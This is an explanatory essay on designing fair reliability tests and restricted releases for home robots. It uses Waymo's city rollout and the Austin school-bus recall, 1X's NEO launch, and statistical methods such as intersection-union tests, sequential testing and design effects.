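The proof concerns the worst case, and real data are often easier to search. Kearns and colleagues used linear regression to search for unfairly treated groups in a dataset on communities and crime, with 18 protected attributes. They also built the search into a training method. An "auditor" algorithm repeatedly finds the group with the worst fairness violation, and a "learner" algorithm adjusts the classifier in response. The resulting classifiers had similar error rates across a very large class of groups and were still reasonably accurate. A robot maker could use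 such a search to find groups that need further testing, but failing to find a weak group would not prove that none exists.

### Why slicing finely always finds a failure

The opposite danger is finding weak groups that are not real. Kearns and colleagues point out that anyone can accuse an imperfect classifier of being unfair to the people it misclassified. Likewise, a robot that fails 50 of 1,000 runs has a success rate of zero in the "group" made up of those 50 runs. Only a robot that never failed could pass a test that allowed such groups.

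More reasonable groups can cause problems too. Suppose a robot's true success rate is 90% in every home, and a tester divides 800 independent runs equally among the groups. The table shows the probability that at least one group scores below 80% by chance.

| Number of groups | Runs in each | Chance that at least one scores below 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 200 | under 0.01% |
| 8 | 100 | 0.6% |
| 20 | 40 | 27% |
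| 80 | 10 | 99.7% |

Kearns and colleagues guard against this by searching only for groups that reasonably simple rules can describe, using traits chosen in advance. They also multiply each group's difference from the average by the group's share of the population, and set a limit on the result. A group with 25% of homes and a success rate 10 points below average scores 2.5 points, while one with 1% of homes and a rate 60 points below average scores 0.6. This weighting prevents false alarms from tiny groups, but it lets a robot fail badly in a rare kind of home, much as a 2% clause does.

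Searching small groups for failures is still useful before a release if the tester retests any suspicious group in new homes before judging it, as with a low-scoring home or region.

### Keeping some test groups secret

A maker that knows which groups will be tested can concentrate its engineering on them and neglect the rest. An outside tester could prevent this by keeping some groups secret until the robot is finished. The maker would then have to build a robot that works well in many kinds of home, because it could not tell which ones would be tested.

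Keeping the groups secret has drawbacks. A maker can reasonably object to failing a standard it was not allowed to read, and secret groups are harder for outsiders to criticise. The tester also has to tell engineers which group failed so that they can fix the problem, which means that group is no longer secret in the next round.

A compromise is to publish a long list and draw the test groups from it at random after the maker has submitted the robot. If the list has 40 groups and the tester draws eight, a robot that is weak in five of the 40 has about a 69% chance of being tested on at least one of them, compared with 20% for a robot that is weak in only one. The draw discourages widespread neglect much better than it protects any particular small group. Any group in which a failure could injure people should be in every test.

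## Releasing only where the tests pass: robotaxi cities and the first home robots

A fair test will sometimes show that a robot works well enough in most groups but not in one or two. The maker can then hold the robot back from everyone or release it only to the groups where it passed. Driverless taxis are the closest working example of this kind of limited release. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opens its service city by city and publishes crash results for the cities where its cars have driven enough miles.

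### How Waymo opens a city

Waymo launched its driverless service in Phoenix, Arizona, in 2020. It carries out a readiness review before entering a new area, adopting a new vehicle or making a major software upgrade, according to Future Transport News' *Waymo details criteria for safe deployment of autonomous vehicles*. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Waymo staff, describes the review as an assessment of the risk that would remain in the new deployment.

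Waymo's review has twelve criteria, and CleanTechnica's *Waymo Discusses How It Knows When Robotaxis Are Safe To Deploy* (2025) quotes the company's summary of them. The cars must meet their stated requirements and perform well for the particular use and location. Waymo must also have reduced the known risks and set up monitoring to catch new ones. The company combines measurements with qualitative judgement because it considers no single measure sufficient.

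Waymo (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no agreed way to decide when a driverless car is ready. It therefore chooses its own criteria, much as home robot manufacturers can choose their own tests under the safety rules.

Waymo also restricts which roads its cars use within a city. At the end of 2025, passengers could take freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix, but not yet in its other cities, according to Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025). The company was preparing to open in more than 20 other cities in 2026, including London and Tokyo, where people drive on the left, so good results in Phoenix are weak evidence of how the cars will perform there.

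### Crash results in five cities

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crash rates with those of human drivers in the same counties. It leaves freeways out of the human figures, adds an estimate of injury crashes not reported to the police, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most.

| City | Miles driven (millions) | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Injury crashes per million miles, human drivers | Reduction |
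|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All five | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo would pass a floor criterion that required fewer injury crashes than local drivers in every city. Los Angeles has Waymo's highest crash rate and its smallest reduction relative to local drivers, but the other cities rank differently on the two measures. Phoenix, for example, has the second-lowest crash rate but the second-smallest reduction, because human drivers there also crash relatively rarely.

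A robot maker could likewise set a fixed minimum, such as 90% success in every group, or compare the robot with how well people manage without it. A robot that folds 80% of the laundry correctly is more useful to someone whose arthritis makes folding impossible than to someone who can do the job in ten minutes.

The smaller cities provide much less evidence. Atlanta's rate comes from about seven injury crashes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.7 per million miles. Waymo also reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes there, but average human drivers would have had only about two over that distance, and would have had none about 15% of the time. In Los Angeles they would have had about ten, so Waymo's record of zero there is much stronger evidence.

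Unfamiliar conditions are most likely to cause trouble in a newly opened city, but such a city has too few miles to appear in the comparison. Waymo therefore uses these figures after a city opens to check whether its reviews are working, not to decide when the city is ready.

### School buses in Austin

Waymo's cars in Austin repeatedly drove past school buses that were loading or unloading children. Texas law requires drivers to stop for these buses and stay stopped until the bus turns off its signals. This was Waymo's most persistent problem in the city, but it did not show in the crash rate because it never caused a collision there.

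The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation on 17 October 2025, after a news report about a Waymo car passing a stopped school bus in Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a car that first stopped, then drove around the front of the bus near children who were getting off. Waymo's fleet was covering about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought similar earlier incidents were likely.

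Waymo's explanation appears in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature for getting out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A software release on 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the way.

Waymo installed a correction in all its cars between 5 and 17 November and formally recalled 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It knew of 12 citations related to the defect.

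By then the Austin school district had documented 19 incidents. On 20 November it demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo disagreed, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. NHTSA also asked in an email whether the company would suspend service at those times (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo believed its software changes were enough and kept driving.

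In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for four hours of tests. Waymo cars illegally passed school buses again on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, bringing the total to 24 violations, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* reported that children were visible in seven of the first 22 recordings.

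The January incident had a different immediate cause from the one in the recall. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the car stopped correctly and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Waymo had corrected one cause of the behaviour, but a car could still pass a school bus if a remote assistant gave it the wrong answer.

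In November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo said the correction was in every car, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Incidents could still have become much rarer, because the defective software had been in wide use for only about two months before the correction was complete, while the period afterwards lasted almost a year.

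Austin's own count reached 19 in about three months and 24 two months later. The slower pace suggests some improvement, although the second period included the winter holidays. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. Outsiders cannot check the national trend, because NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out.

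### A good average and an uncounted failure

Waymo answered criticism in Austin by saying that its cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do. That record is impressive, but a problem with school buses would barely change it. Waymo later reported 7 such crashes, 93% fewer than the about 94 that human drivers would have had. If one of its cars had also hit a child beside a school bus, the reduction would still have been about 91%.

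Austin may not have been the city where Waymo did worst around school buses. The August software went to cars in every city, but Austin's school district had cameras on all 519 of its buses. Public schools in Atlanta recorded six violations, and a city without cameras might have recorded none, however its robotaxis behaved. To get comparable figures, NHTSA asked in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) how often each car had met a stopped school bus and whether Waymo's approach to buses varied by place. Dividing violations by encounters would give a failure rate for each city.

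The comparison with human drivers has the same difficulty. Austin had issued more than 7,000 citations for passing buses, so Waymo's 24 were about 0.3% of the total, but that share is hard to interpret without knowing how many stopped buses each kind of driver met. People make this mistake too, and five of the six vehicles that passed the bus in the January incident had human drivers.

However, an assistant police chief for the district noted that about 98% of the people who received a citation did not receive a second. Comparing Waymo's fleet with a single driver is somewhat unfair, because the fleet had many more chances to reoffend. But its cars share software, so each car will keep making the same mistake until the company corrects it.

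Opening cities one at a time did not protect against this defect, because an update introduced it to cars already in service. An update could also introduce a new weakness in a household robot, so besides repeating its tests, the maker could send each major update to a few homes in every group first.

Closing the Austin service would also have been the wrong restriction, because the defect affected the whole fleet. The district's proposal suited the problem better, because school buses run at predictable hours and Waymo could have applied similar limits in every city. Passengers would have lost more than eight hours of service on each school day, including most of the commuting period.

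Waymo has accepted such limits for other defects. According to NHTSA, the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a remedy for cars that were likely to enter flooded roads. It also restricted freeway driving after finding that cars could enter closed construction zones, according to another NHTSA recall notice. In both cases, it narrowed the operational design domain to address a particular hazard and kept the rest of the service running.

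### NEO's launch in the United States

The first home robots are also due to reach some countries before others. The American company 1X began taking orders for its humanoid NEO in October 2025. It plans to deliver in the United States in 2026 and expand to other markets from 2027. Buyers pay $20,000, or they can subscribe for $499 a month and receive their robots later.

Deliveries of NEO may not have begun. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, expected NEO to reach American homes at the end of 2026. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reports that a California factory is already producing the robots. Market Business News, writing after Figure's test in September, still described the delivery dates as company plans. None of these accounts describes a NEO arriving in a paying customer's home.

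They do not connect the order of countries to test results either. Practical reasons seem more likely, since 1X builds the robots in California and SMARTmania reports that the employees who guide them remotely work in the United States. Waymo describes a review it carries out before entering a new area, but 1X's plan for other countries gives only a date. Unless 1X has set a test result that would allow or delay its launch in the next market, this is an ordinary product launch rather than a restricted release based on reliability.

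1X does restrict what NEO may do. At first, the robot will perform only basic chores by itself, and 1X blocks cooking entirely. For an unfamiliar chore, the owner can schedule a session in which an employee wearing a virtual-reality headset controls the robot. Owners can also mark rooms that NEO must not enter. These limits match particular risks much more closely than restricting release by country does.

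Remote help makes a success rate harder to interpret, though. At an early press demonstration, an operator controlled all of NEO's movements, and the robot still took two minutes to fold one garment and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. A maker should report separate success rates for the robot working alone and working with help. It should also test the helpers, since the remote assistant in Austin turned a correct stop into a violation.

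### Rawls, Harsanyi and four release policies

Whether a maker may sell a robot that serves some customers badly depends partly on how we weigh those customers' losses against other people's gains. Two theories of fairness lead towards different rules. In the 1950s, the economist John Harsanyi imagined people choosing a society without knowing who they would be in it, with an equal chance of being anyone. He argued that a rational person would choose the society with the highest average welfare.

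John Rawls used a similar thought experiment in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), but argued that people in that position should not rely on such probabilities. They would be choosing the terms of their whole lives and could not go back, so they would protect themselves against the worst outcome. Rawls concluded that social and economic inequalities are just only if they benefit the least advantaged.

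Harsanyi replied in 1975 that looking only at the worst outcome is a poor way to make decisions. Someone who did so would turn down an excellent job in another city because the plane might crash on the way.

Rawls's theory supports a worst-group reliability threshold only by analogy. It concerns a society's basic institutions, and Rawls said in 1974 that his rule of protecting the worst-off was not meant for small-scale decisions, such as how a doctor should treat patients. The least advantaged, in his theory, are the people with the poorest prospects in life, so they do not include a wealthy family whose $20,000 robot cannot handle its staircase.

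Harsanyi's argument also fits an average success rate imperfectly, because he was averaging welfare. One failed chore may waste a minute of a household's time, while another may break an heirloom. The first example above had four groups, A to D, making up 70, 15, 10 and 5% of homes, with success rates of 98, 95, 85 and 70%. The table shows the average welfare per chore under four policies, assuming that each completed chore adds one point of welfare, each failure subtracts four, and a household without the robot counts as zero.

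| Policy | A | B | C | D | All homes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell to everyone | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.50 | 0.74 |
| Sell to A, B and C | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Sell to A and B | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.74 |
| Sell to nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Harsanyi's rule favours selling to A, B and C. A rule based only on the worst-off group rejects selling to all four groups but leaves the other three policies tied, since the lowest figure in each is zero. If the next-worst group breaks the tie, this rule also favours selling to A, B and C. So the two rules agree when the maker can decide about each group separately. If it has to sell to all four groups or none, Harsanyi's rule favours selling to all of them and the worst-off rule favours selling to none.

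The example also shows how to choose the floor. If a failure does *c* times as much harm as a success does good, the robot benefits a group only when its success rate exceeds *c*/(1 + *c*). If *c* is four, the minimum is 80%. A 90% floor would then keep the robot from group C even though the robot would benefit that group on average. That floor would make sense only if *c* were nine.

### The levelling-down objection and the replies to it

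If the maker sells to nobody because group D fails, the other three groups lose a useful robot and D gains nothing compared with a restricted release. Derek Parfit called this kind of result levelling down. In his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?*, he considered a world where some people are blind. Anyone who values equality for its own sake has to accept that blinding everybody else would be better in one respect, although it would help no one. Parfit contrasted this with giving extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. On that view, such a loss is not good in any respect.

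Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell applied the objection to machine learning in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023). They argued that many fairness methods equalise results by making them worse for the better-served groups, and proposed raising the worst-served groups to a minimum level instead. Their criticism applies most directly to a release criterion that limits the gap between groups. A minimum level for every group makes the better-served groups worse off only if one failing group blocks sales to all the others.

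A defender of blocking all sales can answer that it puts pressure on the developer. Group D has only 5% of the homes, so once the robot is on sale to the other 95%, the developer may never find it worthwhile to fix the problem. This is a real danger, but blocking all sales to prevent it deprives the other homes of a large benefit. In the example, each month without sales to A, B and C loses an average of 0.77 points per chore across all homes, while raising D's success rate to 95% would add only about 0.04. For the delay to be worthwhile on Harsanyi's view, each month of it would have to bring the improvement forward by about 20 months, or by four if benefits to D counted five times as much.

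A regulator could apply pressure more easily by allowing the restricted release on the condition that the maker publishes new results for the excluded group by a set date. A maker that missed the date could lose permission to enter more markets.

Disclosure may be enough for unfinished chores, but safety needs a minimum that applies whatever the buyer agrees to. Some customers in group D might want the robot anyway, perhaps at a lower price, and excluding them overrides their choice. That is a fair complaint if the worst the robot does is leave towels unfolded, because the buyer will soon notice and can return it. But a few weeks of use won't show a buyer how often the robot injures someone, and a toddler or a relative with dementia cannot agree to the risk. Robotaxis can also endanger people who never chose to use them, such as the children crossing in front of Austin's school buses.

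Restricted release also has a disadvantage, because excluded places produce no data from everyday use. Each remote session with NEO helps train its software, and 1X values data from real homes because their contents and layouts vary so much. Sharing data is optional, but 1X's founder, Bernt Børnich, expects buyers in 2026 to share it. If most of them are American, the robot may improve fastest in American homes and fall further behind elsewhere.

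A maker can reduce this problem by paying volunteers in the excluded places to take part in supervised trials. For example, Waymo and the Austin district collected data together on buses' light patterns. The violations after their car-park test show why a few staged hours cannot replace varied, everyday conditions. Remote operators could also let a robot work in homes where it is not yet reliable alone. But the households that the robot served worst would then give up the most privacy, because strangers would look through its cameras most often there.

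### Accents and visiting children

Waymo can keep its cars inside a boundary on a map. A robot maker can control where it sells its robots and, with more difficulty, where owners use them, but many of the conditions that affect a home robot come and go.

| Where the robot does badly | Possible restriction | How the restriction can fail |
|---|---|---|
| One country | Switch the robot on only in other countries | An owner moves or resells it |
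| Homes with narrow hallways | Measure the home before delivery | The owner puts a cabinet in the hallway |
| One chore | Block that chore in the software | The owner bought the robot mainly for that chore |
| Dim rooms | Stop below a certain light level | The robot becomes useless in the evening |
| Speakers with one accent | Ask for confirmation of doubtful instructions | The robot mishears but registers no doubt |
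| Homes where a child visits | Stop when the robot detects a child | The robot fails to detect the child |

Restrictions on accents and children are the hardest to enforce because they depend on the robot's own perception. A robot cannot reliably stop for a small child behind a sofa unless it can reliably detect the child. Asking buyers about their accents or visitors would not solve the problem. Refusing to sell to people with a particular accent would be discriminatory, and owners may not know months in advance who will come to stay.

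A weakness with certain users also affects a larger share of homes than those users' share of the population. If 5% of people had an accent that the robot often misunderstood, and they were spread evenly among households of three, about 14% of homes would include at least one of them. The real share would be lower because people with the same accent often live together, but counting visitors would raise it.

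For groups like these, the maker has to choose between selling to everyone and selling to no one. The levelling-down objection is also weaker here, because holding the robot back protects the people it would harm. If group D were scattered through all households in this way, its losses would have to count about 31 times as heavily as other people's gains to justify keeping the robot in the example off sale. A weighting that high is hard to defend if the harm is spoiled laundry, but easy if it is serious injury.

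The maker may still be able to withhold one function instead of the whole robot. It could let anyone ask the robot to fold towels but require confirmation on a screen before the robot handles anything hot or sharp. If the robot could not detect children reliably enough to work near them, it would have to leave hot and sharp objects alone in every home, even where the owners never expect a child to visit.

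## A release test worked out for eight kinds of home

A maker that wants to sell a robot for some kinds of home but not others needs a test that can distinguish them. To see how large that test must be, consider a hypothetical robot that folds baskets of towels. Its maker sorts homes into eight groups by size, floor type and brightness, such as small carpeted homes with dim rooms. To pass, the robot must exceed 90% success in every group, at 95% confidence. Its true success rate is 95% in every group, though the maker doesn't know this. Because that rate is above the threshold, a good test should pass the robot nearly every time.

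### One test on the average

The simplest test pools all the runs and passes the robot if the results are too good to be plausible at a true rate of only 90%. The chance of passing a robot whose true rate is 90% should be at most 5%, and the maker accepts a 10% chance of wrongly failing this robot.

NIST's *Sample sizes required*, part of a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, derives the number of runs from the normal approximation. For this robot it is:

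n = ((1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 1.282 × √(0.95 × 0.05)) / 0.05)² = 239

The 1.645 corresponds to the 5% risk, the 1.282 to the 10% risk, and the 0.05 is the difference between 95% and 90%. An exact calculation gives nearly the same answer. To pass, the robot may fail at most 16 of 240 runs, which is an observed success rate of at least 93.3%. A robot with a true success rate of 95% passes 90% of the time, and one with a true rate of 90% passes just under 5% of the time.

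### The same test in every group

If the maker runs this test separately in each group, the robot has a 90% chance of passing each test but a 43% chance of passing all eight (0.9⁸). The maker would therefore hold back a robot that is good enough in every group 57% of the time.

To restore a 90% chance of passing overall, the robot needs a 98.7% chance in each group, because 0.987⁸ is about 0.9. Replacing 1.282 with 2.224 in the formula raises the answer to about 380 runs per group, or about 3,000 in all. This approximation is slightly too low. An exact calculation gives 402 runs per group, with at most 30 failures in each, for a total of 3,216 runs, about 13 times as many as the test on the average needs.

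Robot researchers rarely test on this scale. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) say in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* that most studies report success rates from 20 to 40 trials. *RoboLab* (2026) puts the margin of error for a success rate near 90% at about 19 percentage points with ten trials and about 6 with a hundred. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes unusually thorough tests, with 120 trials per task on two robots that had not collected training data. Success ranged from 93.3% to 99.2% across five tasks. But 120 trials can show a rate above 90% only if at most six fail, so the task at 93.3%, with eight failures, would fall short.

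Many of the test runs are needed because the test demands proof close to the threshold. A maker could instead require only 90 successes in 100 runs in each group, which takes 800 runs. The invented robot would then pass in all eight groups 91% of the time, but a group with a true rate of 88% would also pass about a third of the time. A result of 90 successes in 100 shows only that the true rate exceeds about 84%. That may be enough when a failure means unfinished laundry, provided the maker does not advertise the result as 90%. Drug regulators similarly reduce the testing needed when they ask for consistent results across regions instead of separate proof in each.

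### When eight tests need a correction

Using eight tests doesn't require making each one stricter, because the robot is released only if every group passes. Suppose the robot's true rate in small, dim, carpeted homes is only 90%. The maker can release it wrongly only if that group passes its own test, which happens at most 5% of the time. The other seven groups cannot raise this risk, and if any of them fails, the robot is not released. If all eight groups had a true rate of 90%, a wrongful release would require all eight to pass by luck, with a probability of about 4 in 100 billion.

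Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. The robot is unfit if any group falls short, which is a union of possibilities, and it passes the test only if it passes for every group, which is an intersection. The lecture notes *Hypothesis Testing* illustrate the method with upholstery fabric that has to meet two standards. Berger's *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* applied it to deciding whether to accept a batch of goods.

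In a search for failing groups, by contrast, a single alarm is enough to produce a finding. If none of the eight groups is failing and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 34%. Reducing the risk for each test to 0.625%, which is 5% divided by eight, brings the overall chance back to just under 5%.

The problem also returns under restricted release, where the maker sells only in the groups that pass. If the true rate is exactly 90% in all eight, the maker has a 34% chance of selling in at least one group that should not have passed. With the corrected risk, the maker needs about 610 runs per group for a 90% chance of passing all eight. Methods that shift the allowance for error between tests can reduce this number. *AnyRank* (2026), which ranks several robot control models, shifts its allowance between comparisons as results come in.

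Whether a maker needs the correction depends on what it promises. With or without it, a customer in any one group faces a risk of at most 5%. A regulator that wants 95% confidence in the whole list of approved groups should require the correction.

### Why a small perfect test is a trap

The smallest test that can show a success rate above 90% is 29 runs without a failure, or 232 runs across eight groups. A robot that is 99% reliable in every group would pass all 232 runs only about 10% of the time (0.99²³²). To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need to be 99.95% reliable.

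The table gives the chance of passing all eight groups. Every test in it limits the risk of a wrongful release to 5%.

| Runs per group | Failures allowed in each group | True rate 95% | True rate 97% | True rate 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | under 0.001% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 76 | 3 | 0.2% | 18% | 94% |
| 167 | 10 | 14% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 240 | 16 | 45% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 402 | 30 | 91% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

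A maker that chooses the 29-run test will probably see an excellent robot fail, and will then be tempted to repeat the test until the robot passes. Allowing three failures in 76 runs protects customers equally well and makes an excellent robot much more likely to pass. For tests this small, the maker should calculate probabilities exactly, since NIST advises against the normal approximation below 50 runs when the failure rate is 10%.

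Improving the robot's reliability is the most effective way to shrink the test. A robot that succeeds 97% of the time in every group needs 1,336 runs in total, while one that succeeds 93% of the time would need about 10,000. Real robots will also be more reliable in some groups than in others. A group with a true success rate of 92%, which is above the threshold, will still fail the 402-run test about 60% of the time.

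### Runs in the same home

So far every run has counted as independent, but runs in the same home tend to succeed or fail together. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that robot trials can also be correlated because they share an operator or follow one another without a break.

The usual correction divides the number of runs by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of runs per home and ρ is the correlation between runs in the same home. For a robot with an average success rate of 95%, even a correlation of 0.1 means that the true rates of individual homes typically differ from the average by about seven percentage points.

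If Figure's 420 runs were split evenly across its 30 homes, each home would have 14 runs, and the design effect would be 1 + 13 × 0.1, or 2.3. The 420 runs would then be worth about 183 independent ones. More runs in the same homes would help less and less, because 30 homes with this correlation can never be worth more than 300 independent runs (30/0.1). *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) applies the same logic to tests with unfamiliar objects, where the number of objects counts rather than the number of trials.

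If a tester ignored the correlation and the design effect were 2.3, a group whose true rate is only 90% would pass about 14% of the time instead of 5%, so the test would not provide the claimed 95% confidence.

For the invented robot, each group needs the equivalent of 402 independent runs. The last column below assumes that renting and setting up a home costs as much as ten runs.

| Runs per home | Runs per group | Homes per group | Cost per group, in runs |
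|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 402 | 402 | 4,422 |
| 5 | 563 | 113 | 1,693 |
| 10 | 764 | 77 | 1,534 |
| 14 | 925 | 67 | 1,595 |
| 50 | 2,372 | 48 | 2,852 |

Ten runs per home is cheapest, but anything from five to 14 costs about the same. At ten runs per home, the test would need 616 homes across the eight groups and about 6,100 runs. If each home cost $1,000 including staff, the test would cost about as much as 31 robots at $20,000 each. A company planning to sell thousands of robots could afford that once for one chore, but perhaps not after every software update. The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, and the maker would have to estimate it from a pilot before settling on the number of homes.

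### Harms too rare to count

Testing for harmful acts takes far more runs. Process Excellence Network, a trade site, describes a shortcut called the rule of three, by which 3/p tests without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p. Showing that the robot injures someone or starts a fire in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs therefore takes about 30,000 harmless runs (29,956 exactly).

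Showing this in every group would take 240,000 runs. At ten minutes each, that is 40,000 hours, or 400 hours for each of 100 robots. A single harmful run in a group would raise that group's requirement to about 47,400 runs. If the engineers changed the robot in response, the earlier runs would no longer be evidence about the robot on sale.

A small test that allows no incidents has the same problem here. A robot that causes harm only once in 100,000 runs, ten times better than required, would get through all eight groups without an incident just 9% of the time. Even the required rate of 1 in 10,000 is not comfortable, because 100,000 households each using the robot for one chore a day would see about ten harmful acts daily.

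If the maker had only 30,000 harmless runs, split evenly across the eight groups, each group would have 3,750, enough to show a rate of harm below 1 in 1,250. Even a very large test in homes therefore cannot replace engineers' checks of individual safety functions.

### Borrowing results from other groups

The easiest extra data to get are the results the maker already has from other groups. A hierarchical model uses them by assuming that the groups' true rates vary around a common average. It then pulls each group's estimate towards that average, more strongly when the group has few runs. Brophy and Gelman used this partial pooling across regions in their analysis of the ticagrelor trial.

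Suppose the overall rate is 95% and the typical variation between groups in the model is 2 points. With 50 runs, a group's observed rate has a sampling error of about 3.1 points. The group's own result gets a weight of 2²/(2² + 3.1²), or about 0.3, and the average gets the remaining 0.7. If the assumption is right, the 50 runs are as informative as about 170 would be without pooling.

But if the robot succeeded in only 42 of 50 runs in one group (84%), the model would estimate its true rate there at about 92%, comfortably over the threshold. With 336 successes in 400 runs, also 84%, the estimate would be about 86%. Pooling therefore raises a weak group's estimate most when the maker has tested that group least, which gives the maker a reason to test it as little as possible.

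Pooling assumes that nothing known in advance marks one group as different from the others. *Memory Without Curation* (2026), which pools robot results across tasks for its summary charts, notes that doing so treats results from different tasks as exchangeable. This assumption is often doubtful for kinds of home. If the maker suspects that dim rooms cause trouble, it should not count results from bright rooms as evidence that the robot is reliable in dim ones. Eight groups are also too few to estimate the variation between groups reliably.

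Pooling is more useful for deciding where to test. Liao and colleagues used statistical models that shared results across test conditions to choose the next configuration to try. With a budget of 100 trials, this typically matched the accuracy of random testing with 20 to 40 fewer trials. However, they measured accuracy over all configurations, not in the worst one. Runs chosen for being informative are also not a random sample, so their raw success rate can't go straight into the formulas above, and a suspect group still needs fresh runs.

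### Stopping early

Stopping an ordinary test as soon as the results look convincing breaks its guarantee. Suppose the maker checks one group after 29, 46, 61 and 76 runs, and stops with a pass if it has seen no more than zero, one, two or three failures respectively. Any one of these checks alone would pass a robot with a true success rate of 90% no more than 5% of the time, but the robot has about a 10% chance of passing at least one of the four. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) calls this p-hacking, the usual name for trying analyses until one gives the desired result.

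A sequential test sets its rules so that the tester may look after every run. The classic version, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, keeps a running score for each group. For the invented robot it works like this:

1. Start at zero.
2. Add 0.054 for each success, which is the logarithm of 0.95/0.90.
3. Subtract 0.693 for each failure, because a failure is half as likely at 95% as at 90%.
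4. Pass the group when the score reaches 3.0, and fail it when the score falls to −4.3.

At a score of 3.0, the results are 20 times as likely if the true rate is 95% as if it is 90%. A group can pass with 56 successes in a row, and each failure cancels about 13 successes. A robot with a true rate of 95% needs about 175 runs per group on average, or 1,400 in total, which is less than half as many as the fixed test requires. If its true rate were about 93%, the average would rise to about 350 runs per group, and some groups would need many more. The maker therefore can't know in advance how many runs the test will take.

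Reported savings in robotics are smaller. *Physical AI* cites a sequential test for comparing two control models with 10 to 50 trials, which reduced the number of trials by up to 32%. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (Holmes and Walker, 2026) describes a way to convert any fixed-size test into one that can stop early. After each result, the procedure calculates the probability that the full test would end in a pass, assuming the robot is only at the threshold for the remaining runs. It stops when that probability is high enough. Telford describes a simpler compromise for testing devices, a two-stage plan in which the tester decides after a first batch whether to run a second.

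Correlation between trials in the same home complicates all of these methods. A lucky streak in one easy home could push a group past the threshold, so the score should be updated one whole home at a time and account for the design effect.

One form of early stopping needs no special statistics. In the 402-run test, a group fails at its 31st failed run, and if every group must pass, the whole test can end there. A group with a true success rate of 80% reaches that point after about 155 runs on average. The maker should start with the group it trusts least, because if that group fails, the maker saves about 2,800 runs in the other seven. The order of testing doesn't affect the risk of a wrongful release.

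### Robots that test themselves

Automation can reduce the cost of each run. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) replaces the person who normally supervises a robot arm with three learned or programmed components. An image model judges whether the task succeeded. A separate control model, trained on about 100 demonstrations, puts the objects back. Safety checks restart stalled motors and call a person if that fails.

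One arm opened and closed a drawer about 850 times in 24 hours and needed help three times. The researchers estimate that this cuts human time by more than 99%. Across five tasks and six control models, the automated results correlated at 0.942 with results from tests run by people. At 850 runs a day, 3,216 runs would take less than four days.

However, they would all be runs at one table, and by the argument about homes, thousands of runs in one place provide little information about a group. Zhou and colleagues list mobile robots as future work because it is harder to return a whole room to its starting state and to judge success when part of the room is out of view. Runs within a long session are also correlated. After about eight hours, the arm's motors overheated and its success rate fell, so the researchers added a 20-minute pause every six hours.

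Automatic scoring also makes mistakes. When Zhou and colleagues checked 50 runs, they found three that the system had wrongly scored as successes. If a scorer counts a quarter of failures as successes, a robot with a true success rate of 88% appears to reach 91%. ASTM (2023), a standard for estimating defect rates, allows testers to correct for misclassification if they have reliably established how often it happens. With that correction, the robot would have to show a scored failure rate below 7.5% instead of 10%, which raises the requirement from about 380 runs per group to about 520. The maker would also have to check the scorer separately in each group, because a camera that works poorly in dim rooms may miss failures there.

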